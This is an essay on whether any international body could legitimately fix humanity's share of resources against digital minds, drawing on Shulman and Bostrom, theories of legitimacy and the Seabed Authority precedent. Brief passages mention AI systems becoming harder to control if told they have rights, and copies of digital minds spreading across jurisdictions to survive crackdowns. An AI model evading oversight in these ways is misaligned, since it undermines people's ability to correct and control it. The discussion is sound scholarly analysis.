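# Could an international body legitimately decide humanity's share of resources against digital minds?

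## What would be decided, and who might decide it

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may have interests of its own, since it may be able to suffer, enjoy its existence, or want things. If such minds come to exist and their interests count morally, they will have a claim on energy and raw materials that humans also need. Somebody may then have to write a settlement, a set of rules that fix how much goes to humans and how much to digital minds. Whoever agrees to it on humanity's behalf will need a mandate, an authorisation to decide for others within stated limits. Whether an international body could hold such a mandate is a question for political philosophy and international law more than for computer science.

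Researchers and companies disagree about whether any digital mind exists today. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, is drafting policies on "model welfare" and plans to bar users from repeatedly treating its AI cruelly, according to *Is AI conscious?* (2026), a summary of BBC reporting. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, argued in September 2026 that treating AI as conscious could be catastrophic, partly because systems told that they have rights might become harder to control. Jeff Sebo, who directs a centre on minds and ethics at New York University, thinks the probability of AI consciousness is low but not zero. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that current neural network architectures make consciousness unlikely, and that even if such a system were conscious, it would lack the unified, lasting self that personhood requires. They want developers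 to adopt designs with minimal capacity for consciousness. Resources would have to be divided between humans and digital minds only if that advice fails or comes too late.

### Why equal treatment could exhaust human budgets

The case that digital minds might have very large claims on resources comes mainly from Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020). Its central term is "super-beneficiary", meaning a being far more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being. The idea descends from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than the people making the sacrifice lose. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom claim that engineers could build such a being.

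They describe several ways digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. Software copies quickly and exactly, so a population of digital minds could grow as fast as its owners can add hardware. Each mind might cost far less to keep alive than a human body does. On fast hardware, a mind could experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers could also remove the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasure, or give a mind preferences that cost almost nothing to satisfy. Some of these ways depend on a particular theory of well-being, but low living costs matter on almost any view that grants digital minds moral status and takes costs into account.

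An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, points out a slip in this list. A super-beneficiary is by definition efficient at converting resources into well-being, but fast copying shows only that digital minds could be numerous. The correction is fair, though a very large population with modest needs can exhaust a public budget as surely as a small one with huge needs.

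Shulman and Bostrom's best illustration is universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose as a remedy for unemployment caused by AI. Suppose digital minds have at least as strong a claim to the payment as humans. Suppose also, as they do at one point, that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. A month of human life then costs as much as 120 months of digital life. If a fund just large enough to pay every human twice the cost of living is instead shared equally with digital minds, the payment falls to human subsistence once there are as many digital minds as humans. It falls to the subsistence level of a digital mind about eight doublings later, when there are 239 digital minds per human. Spending the money where it does the most good would be even worse for humans, because a year of life for a digital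 mind would take priority over a day of life for a person.

The Forum post answers that equal treatment need not mean equal payments. Many states pay disability benefits only to some citizens, and few people call that unfair to the able-bodied. By the same reasoning, a state could pay humans more because they need more. This answers the charge of discrimination, but the fund would still run out, only later. In the illustration above, payments according to need would use up all the money once there were 120 digital minds per human, about seven doublings after the two populations are equal in size. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that protecting humans would take some combination of unequal treatment and limits on how fast digital minds reproduce.

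Both measures look objectionable when applied to people, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They propose testing a rule by considering whether we would accept it for humans with the same capacities. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably restrict the practice, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond for each child's upkeep or by issuing permits under a quota. Voting rules would need similar changes. Under one person, one vote, a vast digital majority would control taxation and property law, so someone who creates copies might have to share a single vote with them.

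### Three policies, and no one to adopt them

Shulman and Bostrom then compare three ways of dividing everything:

- (A) humans receive 100% of resources;
- (B) super-beneficiaries receive 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

A utilitarian who cares only about total well-being ranks B first but finds C about 99.99% as good as B. From an ordinary human point of view, A is best, but Shulman and Bostrom suggest that C may be more than 90% as desirable, because an economy of digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. Before anyone knows which side will prevail, each therefore has reason to give up a chance at its first choice for a better chance of C. The compromise also guards against the possibility that either side is wrong about what matters.

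The utilitarian half of this is arithmetic. The human half is less certain, and according to the Forum post, nobody has spelled out the argument for it. Presumably extra wealth matters less and less to people who already have a great deal, but the argument depends heavily on how quickly it stops mattering. Suppose benefit rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Policy C then gives humans 90% of the gain over today that A would bring only if total wealth reaches 10<sup>40</sup> times its present level, because with a share of one ten-thousandth, humans lose four of those forty tenfold steps. If benefit levels off once everyone has a superb life, far less growth would be enough. A more modest point holds under either assumption: in a world a billion times richer than ours, 0.01% would still make humanity a hundred thousand times richer than it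 is now.

The argument does not single out 0.01% either. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest several minimum shares for humans, very tentatively and with decreasing confidence. Everybody should at least have access to a fantastically good life. Each person might also be due one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which comes to 0.0008% for eight billion people. Existing humanity might also control a significant fraction, such as 10%, which is more than ten thousand times as much. Moral philosophy may rule out the extremes, but somebody still has to choose from the wide range that remains.

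Shulman and Bostrom leave open who could authorise the choice. They see the harder problem as keeping the compromise in force once digital minds outnumber and outpace humans, and they suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it. That would help with enforcement, but it would not show that anyone had been entitled to make the bargain, and consent that a designer has built into a mind is weak evidence that the bargain is fair to that mind. Bostrom and Shulman say in the later paper that informed consent cannot reliably protect AIs if someone has engineered it. It is a separate question what would give a body the right to accept 0.01%, or 10%, on behalf of people who might have held out for more.

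### Why the question is international

Any government can decide what its own treasury pays out, and states already treat their citizens more generously than poorer foreigners. But a national settlement would leave out most of the resources to be divided. Bostrom and Shulman expect the overwhelming majority of future resources and populations, even within the solar system, to be in outer space, where existing rules of territory and property offer no stable framework. They want states to supplement the Outer Space Treaty, the 1967 agreement on what states may do beyond Earth. They worry about a race in which the society that reaches unclaimed resources first could grow until it dwarfs the others and could then easily coerce them.

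Competition also weakens any state on Earth that acts alone, because digital minds would work, and a government that limited their number would lose output to a neighbour that did not. For this reason Bostrom and Shulman prefer multilateral action to strict unilateral rules that would leave the most conscientious countries and companies unable to keep up, though in 2023 they also thought it premature to call for government regulation. The hardware is already concentrated. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. If digital minds appear on machines distributed like these, most of them will be under the jurisdiction of two governments, whose decisions will affect nearly two hundred other countries.

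Some of those consequences cross borders. Work done on a server can compete with human labour in any country with an internet connection, and Shulman and Bostrom think unchecked copying could push wages down towards the running cost of a machine, below what a human can live on. An organisation of many like-minded copies could spread over several jurisdictions and survive a crackdown in any one of them. Populations of digital minds would also be tempting targets for conquest, because an attacker could hack or replace them, leave the hardware intact and take over its production.

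### An invented treaty as a common case

An invented treaty makes it easier to compare the bodies that might claim a mandate. Under this treaty, humans keep 1% of all energy and materials newly brought into use, and each state caps the number of digital minds created on its territory each year. The treaty has no end date. Its share for humans is a hundred times that of Shulman and Bostrom's policy C and a tenth of the most generous minimum in the later paper.

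The 1% applies only to new supply, so assume that humans also keep everything they use now. When total use has grown tenfold, they would hold about 11% of it. When it has grown a hundredfold, they would hold about 2%, though that would be roughly twice the amount they use today. A body that accepts this term gives up 99% of all future growth on behalf of eight billion people, much of it in places that belong to no state. The difficulty is getting those people's consent. A government that never joined the treaty could mine an asteroid and keep the whole yield without breaking a promise, but its citizens would find that others had given up their share.

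The cap on new minds depends on the host states, the states where the hardware is located or registered. They would have to count the minds inside private data centres and give up the income from any they forbid. A handful of them could make the cap ineffective by refusing to join, or by joining and undercounting.

A treaty with no end date binds people not yet born and digital minds that did not exist when it was signed. If the negotiators misjudge which machines are conscious, or how much humans will need, the treaty provides no occasion to correct the mistake. Bostrom and Shulman advise against "making too many specific permanent choices early", especially choices that could remove the will to reverse them.

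### What exists in late 2026

The closest thing to a universal forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN first convened in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members sit, created the Dialogue by consensus through Resolution 79/325. The Dialogue meets next in New York in May 2027. The UN describes its purpose as discussing international cooperation and sharing good practice, so its mandate is only to talk. According to EJIL: Talk!, delegations started from different principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay based their statements on human rights law, whereas the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Delegations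 came closest to agreement on widening access to AI.

Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, said on the opening day that governments do not need to wait for a structure that all 193 members agree on (Donmez, 2026). She was talking about protecting children, which a coalition can start doing alone and others can join later. A coalition would find it harder to start dividing all new resources, because its members can give up only their own claims.

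A scientific panel of 40 members, who serve three-year terms, accompanies the Dialogue. The General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, AP (2026) reported, with the United States and Paraguay against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, and the other 72 members not voting. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". The United States, which has three quarters of the leading computing power, thus objected even to an advisory body. The United Nations emphasises that the members serve as experts in a personal capacity, independent of any government, so they represent nobody. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July, groups its findings under seven headings that range from AI science to human rights and child safety. None of the headings mentions the moral status of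 AI systems or the sharing of resources with them.

A brief search of the news up to December 2026 found no official body that had taken up how to divide resources with digital minds. The closest official activity concerns legal personhood, on which governments are moving in opposite directions. Hoel and Aguirre report that at least four states, apparently American ones, explicitly prohibit AI personhood, while Delaware is exploring a form of company that an AI agent would run alone. Such laws matter for any future settlement because a digital mind that cannot own property could hold its share only through a human or corporate trustee.

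## What would give a body the right to decide

Suppose an international body agrees that humans will get 1% of new resources, and someone thinks they should have held out for 10%. Apart from fear or convenience, that person has a reason to accept 1% only if the body had the right to decide. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane 2006) calls an institution legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it does. An institution can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. An advertising campaign might persuade most of the world that six negotiators spoke for humanity even if they had no right to, and a body with the right to decide might lose the public's trust in a scandal. Polls can measure how many people believe a body has the right to decide, but not whether they are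 correct. The belief still matters in practice, because a settlement that most people reject is unlikely to last.

If a body has the right to rule, people have a reason to comply with its rules whether or not they approve of each one. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. A club member who agreed to follow the club's rules, for example, has a reason to follow even those she finds useless. Legitimacy is also less demanding than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, so if each of them supported only fully just institutions, hardly any institution would win enough support to work. That would hinder progress towards justice, which depends on working institutions. On this view, a body could have the right to agree to a 1% share for humanity even if the just share were 5%.

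### Binding humans and binding digital minds

A body that adopts a settlement claims authority over both humans and digital minds. Humans must ask for no more than 1% of new supply, and digital minds must leave that 1% alone and accept a cap on their numbers. The body's authority over each group needs separate support. A trade union can commit its members to a wage offer, but their votes give it no authority over the employer.

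Scherz, in *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, distinguishes those who are subject to an institution's rules from those who are merely affected by them. Subjects need a reason to comply, while those merely affected need only a reason not to interfere. Digital minds would be subjects of the example settlement because its cap restricts self-copying. Even unanimous human consent would not give them a reason to comply.

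Existing theories of legitimacy may not fit human rule over digital minds at all. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that these theories assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so that the ruled can follow their rulers' reasons and recognise arbitrary treatment. He considers a superintelligent system that governs humans, and argues that citizens could not understand its reasons and would permanently lack effective power to contest its conduct. In his view, both failures call for new theory because better institutional design would not repair them. Human rule over digital minds is a different case, but it also involves authority between very unlike minds.

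The tests below concern only a body's authority to bind humans. A body could pass all of them and still have no right to rule digital minds.

### The complex standard

Buchanan and Keohane wrote with bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the Kyoto climate regime in mind. They reject three simpler standards of legitimacy before proposing their own. The consent of states is not enough, partly because an illegitimate government cannot make an institution legitimate by consenting to it. The consent of democratic states is a better standard but still insufficient, because a weak democracy has little real choice about joining the WTO, so many steps separate voters from international officials that the popular will has only nominal influence, and many of the people affected don't live in democracies. The third standard, an equal say for everyone on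 Earth, would require a global public and a global political structure, and neither exists.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's alternative, the complex standard, there is a strong presumption that an institution needs the ongoing consent of democratic states, but no single state has a veto. For example, Switzerland's absence from the UN until 2002 did not make the UN illegitimate, and an institution for restraining unjust wars does not lose legitimacy because a democracy waging one objects to it. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might renew their consent by periodically reaffirming the founding treaty. The example settlement has no such procedure, so it would rest indefinitely on what the electorates of one decade accepted.

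An institution must also be minimally acceptable morally, which means that it must not persist in serious injustice. Buchanan and Keohane mainly mean violations of the least controversial human rights: physical security, liberty and subsistence. They keep the list short because people disagree about longer ones. The example settlement could still fail this test, because it gives 1% of the new supply to humans as a group, with no rule for dividing that share among them. Total human consumption could double while a billion people went short of food. Buchanan and Keohane do warn against "duty dumping", which is assigning a duty to whichever institution has the means to fulfil it. But a body that has just given away the other 99% can hardly claim that it has no responsibility for hunger.

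The institution must also offer a comparative benefit, meaning something that people could not get without it. Its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better, even after accounting for the drawbacks of switching. Scherz points out that a world with no institution is a poor baseline, since it may already contain severe human rights violations. A settlement that prevented a race for unclaimed resources would easily beat having none, but the more telling comparison is with the same treaty limited to a ten-year term, which it might not beat.

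Who benefits also matters. Karlsson Schaffer (2010), in *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, objects that Buchanan and Keohane leave this open. A body that restricts migration might suit the governments of both rich and poor countries while harming the migrants. Likewise, almost all the gains from digital labour could go to the host states, and humanity's average gain would still look large.

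An institution has integrity when what it does matches what it professes. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme, which allowed Iraq to sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies, and 3,614 companies sold it $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods. More than half of these companies paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. A body that divided all new energy and materials would oversee far larger sums and rely on states to count the digital minds they host.

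Outsiders often cannot see whether an institution meets these conditions, so the last part of the standard concerns information and the means of contesting what the institution does. Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into standards, information and the power to impose sanctions. An institution can have all three and still serve the wrong people. The World Bank, for example, has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. People outside an institution must therefore be able to challenge both its goals and who gets to hold it to account, which requires public justifications and accessible records. If an institution withholds these, outsiders have reason to suspect that it fails the conditions, just as a buyer suspects a fault when the seller of a used car refuses to let a mechanic look at it. Buchanan and Keohane concede that negotiators may posture in public and wreck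 a deal, but they would still make openness the rule and require a reason for each exception.

### The dispute over democracy

In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the political scientist Robert Dahl concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He argued that citizens of democratic countries already find it notoriously difficult to control their governments' decisions on foreign affairs, so he saw little reason to expect them to gain as much influence over an international system as they have over domestic policy. If Dahl was right, anyone who thinks that only a democratic decision could justify giving up 99% of future growth must conclude that no international body may make that decision.

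Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a ‘Democratic Deficit’ in World Politics?*, replies that such critics measure international bodies against an ideal that no country attains. Real voters have limited time and knowledge, and democracies delegate many decisions, both to use expertise and to protect individuals from temporary majorities. If an international body performs about as well as the national systems it partly replaces, Moravcsik would give it the benefit of the doubt. He argues that the European Union meets this standard but cautions against generalising hastily from Europe.

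The comparison with real democracies is fair, but it supports a resource settlement less than it supports the European Union. Moravcsik's examples of decisions that voters sensibly leave to others include approving medical drugs. The nearest domestic equivalent to giving up 99% of future growth is a constitutional change, which in many democracies requires a supermajority or a referendum. By that standard, such a settlement needs more popular authorisation than an ordinary treaty.

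The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that legitimacy can come from fair agreement between states. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (Lefkowitz, 2016) sets out and criticises this position. He thinks fellow citizens share a "common world", meaning their interests are so entangled that the law treats them as equals only if each has an equal say in it. People in different countries have much less in common and much more unequal stakes, so Christiano proposes a "fair democratic association", in which democratic states make treaties under free and fair conditions and may decline to join. The freedom to decline protects a country that would be repeatedly outvoted in a world parliament.

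Lefkowitz thinks states have this freedom to stay out of a common legal order only as long as they can treat one another justly by restricting their dealings. Where people cannot avoid interacting, justice requires common rules, which is how Kant argued for the state. Lefkowitz cites climate policy as one of perhaps very few matters in which everyone on Earth has a significant and roughly equal stake. Dividing resources with digital minds looks like another, since no country could easily escape its effects on wages or on unclaimed resources. If the comparison holds, states may have a duty to accept some common rule. Christiano's principle of equality would then call for giving people an equal say in writing it, but the institutions through which they could have that say do not exist.

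Lefkowitz defends international law without requiring democracy or fair agreement, relying instead on two conditions for legitimate authority set by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. First, people must act more in line with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by following their own judgement. Second, acting rightly in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself. National politicians know little about foreigners' interests and have strong incentives to neglect them, so an international body need not be very good to improve on their judgement. Lefkowitz thinks that if an institution meets the complex standard, this is evidence that its officials are trying in good faith to find out what justice requires.

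Christiano grants that such an institution may produce tolerable results, but denies that it gives people a reason to comply "even when we disagree with the outcomes". Lefkowitz answers that this rejects a good institution because it isn't perfect. Lefkowitz is probably right about trade rules. A settlement with digital minds is harder to defend this way, because a body that decides only once has no record from which people could tell whether it judges better than they do. People are also plausibly entitled to decide for themselves, even badly, how much of the future humanity should keep.

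### Higher stakes and the cost of waiting

Some critics find the complex standard too weak even for existing institutions. Choe (2012), in *Just International Normative Structure*, complains that it sets no clear threshold between legitimate and illegitimate institutions, does not directly require fair dealing or impartial review, and has no enforcement mechanism. A developing country that borrows from the World Bank has no protection comparable to the lending laws and constitutional rights that a poor customer can rely on when borrowing from a local American bank.

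Karlsson Schaffer also finds the consent requirement vague, since it has no rule for weighing India's consent against Iceland's. He mainly objects that Buchanan and Keohane attribute political conflict to a lack of knowledge, and so expect more information and discussion to reduce disagreement about global justice. He thinks people often know enough and simply want different things. He seems right about the choice between 1% and 10%. Better estimates of what humans need would narrow the range, but a host state that depends on income from digital labour and a country with no data centres could accept the same estimates and still disagree about the share.

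The standard's best feature, its reliance on later correction, also fits this case badly. Buchanan and Keohane are lenient about how an institution starts out because they expect outsiders to keep exposing its faults and the institution to keep correcting them. A trade body can rewrite a bad rule on patents, but a conference that divides all future resources and then dissolves leaves no institution to petition. By the time a mistake became obvious, billions of digital minds might depend on the resources that humans wanted back.

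Scherz argues that the more power an institution has to set rules, the more demanding the conditions it must meet to be legitimate. She measures that power by how many issues the rules cover, how sensitive those issues are, whether the rules apply directly or only after states put them into law, and what effects they have, including unintended ones. Institutions at the lowest of her three levels, such as the International Telecommunication Union, which handles technical coordination, must respect human rights and have the ongoing consent of democratic states. Those at the middle level must also let the people affected discuss and contest their rules. Institutions are at the highest level if their rules apply directly to people and also cover many issues, concern a sensitive domain or have large effects. They must actively protect human rights, represent people through democratic states, and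 let individuals as well as states participate by right.

The example settlement would formally be at the middle level, because states would carry out the cap themselves. But Scherz treats rules as direct in effect if some states have practically no option of refusing them, and a poor country facing a treaty among the host states might have none, so the settlement belongs at the top level. Scherz thinks a voluntary association of democratic states could best meet the requirements at that level, but leaves open what should happen when undemocratic states are also members, as they would be in any worldwide body. Her four measures don't include how long a decision lasts or how hard it is to undo. A permanent settlement should have to meet stricter requirements for that reason too, because people who later stopped supporting it couldn't take back the power they gave.

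Every additional requirement takes time, though, and delay also harms people. If the number of digital minds doubled each year, it would grow about a thousandfold during ten years of gathering ratifications. Some people's wages could fall below the price of food in the meantime, and it would not help them that nobody had exceeded a mandate. Buchanan and Keohane allow for such cases by accepting an institution that fails one or two of their substantive conditions if no feasible alternative exists, life without it would be "sufficiently grim", and it has the resources and the will to correct its defects.

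An emergency of this kind might justify a cap on new digital minds for the coming year, which the body could lift the year after. It would not justify fixing the human share for ever, because a decision about asteroids in 2300 can wait without anyone going hungry next year. A permanent share also fails the condition that the defect be correctable. A weakly authorised body might therefore have the right to impose the example settlement's cap temporarily, but not to agree to its 1% share.

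### Six tests for a mandate

The six tests below draw mainly on the complex standard, with a separate test for how a body treats those who refuse. Most are matters of degree. Buchanan and Keohane hold the same of their own substantive conditions, so that an institution's claim is stronger the more of them it satisfies and the more fully it does so. But a high score on one test cannot always make up for a low score on another. Competence cannot replace authorisation because, as the philosopher David Estlund has argued, knowing best does not give someone the right to rule. A decision that is harder to revise also needs clearer authorisation.

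| Test | Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Did the people whom the decision will bind, or representatives entitled to act for them, empower the body to decide this particular matter? | The body relies on a general charter, or on a mandate for something else. |
| Representation | Does everyone whose share is at stake have somebody in the negotiations with a reason to defend it? | A large group, such as people in countries without data centres or people not yet born, has no one to speak for it. |
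| Accountability | Can the people bound by the decision learn how the body reached it, and impose a cost on those responsible? | Only the largest funders or the host states can punish the decision-makers. |
| Competence | Can the body find out what it needs to know and carry out what it decides? | It depends on unverified counts of digital minds from states that gain by undercounting. |
| Treatment of dissenters | Do those who refuse get a fair hearing, keep their basic rights and have an alternative they can live with? | Refusal costs so much that a weak state's consent is nominal. |
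| Revisability | Can people change the decision later, before its effects become permanent? | The decision has no review date, or changing it requires the agreement of those who profit from it. |

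## Precedents for acting on behalf of mankind

A settlement with digital minds would need a body that acts for the whole species, and one already exists, at least on paper. The International Seabed Authority governs mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, which makes up most of the ocean floor, under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 137 of the Convention vests all rights in the minerals there in "mankind as a whole, on whose behalf the Authority shall act".

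The Authority's mandate is explicit and covers a single subject, so it meets part of the authorisation test better than any general charter could. But the Authority took 24 years to set up, powerful states rewrote its terms, and it has not yet shared out any mining revenue.

### From a declaration to a treaty

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the deep seabed should belong to all humanity. At the time, many people expected companies to start collecting polymetallic nodules, lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) declared the area the common heritage of mankind, meaning that no state owns it and whoever manages it must do so for everyone. The declaration passed by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, mostly from the Soviet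 bloc.

The declaration was not binding, so states negotiated a treaty. Part XI of the 1982 Convention forbids any state to claim the Area and requires that mining there benefit humankind as a whole and that the proceeds be shared equitably. It also provides for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority would own. A company or state that wanted a mining site had to propose two of similar value, and the Authority would keep one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Under the original terms, private miners also had to sell their technology to the Enterprise, member states had to help finance the Enterprise, and a production ceiling protected countries that mine the same metals on land.

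The United States voted against the Convention, and Britain and West Germany refused to sign it. Sixty states had ratified it by November 1993, enough to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The Authority was about to begin acting on mankind's behalf without most of the states that could mine the seabed or fund its work.

Governments avoided this by rewriting Part XI before it took effect. The 1994 agreement on implementing Part XI removed the duty to transfer technology, the production ceiling and the duty to finance the Enterprise. It also set aside the Convention's provisions for a review conference, gave the main economic interests a collective veto, and reserved a Council seat for the world's largest economy, the United States. Most industrial states then joined. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July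 2026* (2026), the Authority now has 172 members, including the European Union. Of these, 155 are parties to the 1994 agreement, while the other 17 have never ratified it, although the Authority operates under its terms.

The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but its Senate has never consented to either treaty. The Authority's members elected Italy to the Council in July 2026 on the understanding that Italy would give up its seat if the United States joined.

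The 1994 agreement was partly a surrender, but without it the Authority would have spoken for mankind with hardly any industrial members, and its rules would have had little effect on anyone able to break them. Still, the states that held out got better terms because they were strong, and the developing countries that had ratified in good faith lost terms they had won. A state that hosts most of the world's digital minds could expect the same reward for holding out.

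### How the Authority decides

Every member has one vote in the Assembly, which sets general policy, approves budgets and gives final approval to mining rules. However, the 1994 agreement requires the Assembly to base its decisions on the Council's recommendations in financial matters and any other matter within the Council's competence. If the Assembly does not accept a recommendation, it can only send it back to the Council.

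The Council has 36 members, whom the Assembly elects in five groups. Four seats go to large consumers or importers of the relevant metals, four to the biggest investors in seabed mining, and four to major exporters. Six go to developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked or island states, and the remaining 18 are filled to ensure a fair geographical spread. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails, most substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority, and a majority of any one of four chambers can block them. Consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing countries in the other two groups form the fourth. Three of the four large consumers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support.

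Decisions that cost money also depend on the 15-member Finance Committee. The five largest contributors are entitled to seats on it as long as members' contributions fund the Authority. The Committee decides questions of substance by consensus, so a single large contributor can hold up a recommendation.

The voting rules make it easier to approve a mine than to agree on who benefits from it. Rules for sharing revenue need consensus in the Council, so a single objection can stop them. A mining plan that the Authority's expert commission recommends goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two members of a four-seat chamber could therefore block a rejection that the other 34 Council members supported. If the Council does nothing, the plan normally takes effect after 60 days.

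Formal membership also exaggerates how many countries take part. Only 85 member states sent representatives to the Assembly in July 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) lists 49 members that were at least two years behind with their contributions, and a state that far behind can lose its vote. Six had never paid anything, though together they owed only $91,263. A voluntary fund that helps experts from developing countries attend the Authority's specialist committees was overdrawn by $115,418, and a similar fund for Council meetings held $18,476. Observers also complained that the Council settled several matters in long closed meetings, then approved them in its final hour without discussing them in plenary. A seat in such a body gives a poor country little representation if it cannot pay for a delegate,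 or if the real discussion happens elsewhere.

### What mankind would receive

The Convention sets one share as a percentage. A coastal state may control the seabed more than 200 nautical miles from its shore if its continental shelf extends that far. Under Article 82, a state that extracts oil, gas or minerals there pays nothing for the first five years of production at a site. It pays 1% of the value in the sixth year, and the rate rises by one percentage point a year until it reaches 7% in the twelfth. A state whose field produced $1 billion a year for 20 years would therefore pay $840 million, or 4.2% of the $20 billion total. The Authority would distribute the money among the Convention's member states. Developing countries that are net importers of the resource are exempt.

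Members have not agreed what companies will pay for mining in the Area itself or how to divide the money. The International Seabed Authority's Finance Committee has been working on the division for years and set out its thinking in *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021). The formulas economists have prepared for the committee use population and income, so that poorer countries receive more per head.

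A simple formula of this kind divides each country's population *P* by its income per head *y*, raised to a power *η*, and makes the country's payment proportional to the result:

payment to country *i* = total fund × (*P<sub>i</sub>* / *y<sub>i</sub><sup>η</sup>*) ÷ (sum of *P* / *y<sup>η</sup>* over all countries)

When *η* is 0, every person counts equally regardless of income. When *η* is 1, someone in a country five times poorer counts five times as much. Suppose the Authority had $78 million to divide among three invented countries.

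| Country | Population | Income per head | Payment if *η* = 0 | Payment if *η* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | $50,000 | $15 million | $3 million |
| B | 200 million | $10,000 | $60 million | $60 million |
| C | 10 million | $2,000 | $3 million | $15 million |

If *η* is 0, each country receives 30 cents per person. If *η* is 1, country A receives 6 cents per person and country C receives $1.50. If *η* is one half, A and C each receive about $7 million in total. Economists can calculate the results of each value of *η*, but choosing one means deciding how much more a poor person's dollar matters than a rich person's.

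Members haven't decided whether to make such payments. The Finance Committee's 2026 report discusses a Common Heritage Fund, which might distribute money directly to states or spend it on purposes such as development and training. An independent consultant has drafted a framework for the fund, but the fund remains a concept. Even direct payments would go to governments, and some lawyers think that "mankind" in the Convention means only states for the purpose of receiving benefits. A citizen of a corrupt state might therefore receive nothing despite being a beneficiary in name.

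The sums may be tiny as well. In *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet (2026) doubt that the Finance Committee's proposals would produce the material benefits that the Convention leads developing countries to expect. Greenpeace, which publicises the analysis, says that little if anything would remain after administrative costs and compensation funds. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining and so has an interest in that conclusion, but a delegate at the July 2026 session also worried that mining would earn the Authority "little money". Even $1 billion a year with no deductions would come to about 12 cents for each person on Earth.

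The Enterprise was supposed to mine on mankind's behalf, but it is hardly in a position to do so. The Finance Committee recommended a budget of $794,500 for it for 2027 and 2028 together, which may pay for a small office but is too little to buy a mining ship.

### The United States licenses its own miners

Commercial mining has not begun in the deep sea. The Authority has issued exploration contracts, but its members have not agreed on rules for extraction. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) dates the start of work on a mining code to 2000 and predicts that negotiations will continue into 2027. Naoero, the Pacific state better known as Nauru, sponsors a mining contractor and complained at the July session that "a process that outlasts its own purpose delivers nothing to no one". Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or a precautionary pause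 because scientists know so little about the ecosystems that mining would damage.

The United States is proceeding under its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which allows the government to license American citizens and companies to mine in international waters. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains that Congress meant the Act as an interim measure while states negotiated the Convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under the Act. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the Act, allowed companies to apply for exploration and mining rights together.

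The American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day. It wants to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific. The Authority has given exploration contracts for part of that area to two sister companies sponsored by Naoero and Tonga. African members of the Authority calculate that applications made outside the Convention overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise. An American licence could therefore let a private company mine sites that the Authority had set aside for mankind.

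NOAA found in May 2026 that the application fully complied with the Act's requirements. Conservation groups sued in September, and the Center for Biological Diversity, in *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), accuses the agency of withholding documents the public had a right to examine. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The decision may take longer, because a NOAA official quoted in van Dyke's industry newsletter, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, promised a first mining permit only within twelve months.

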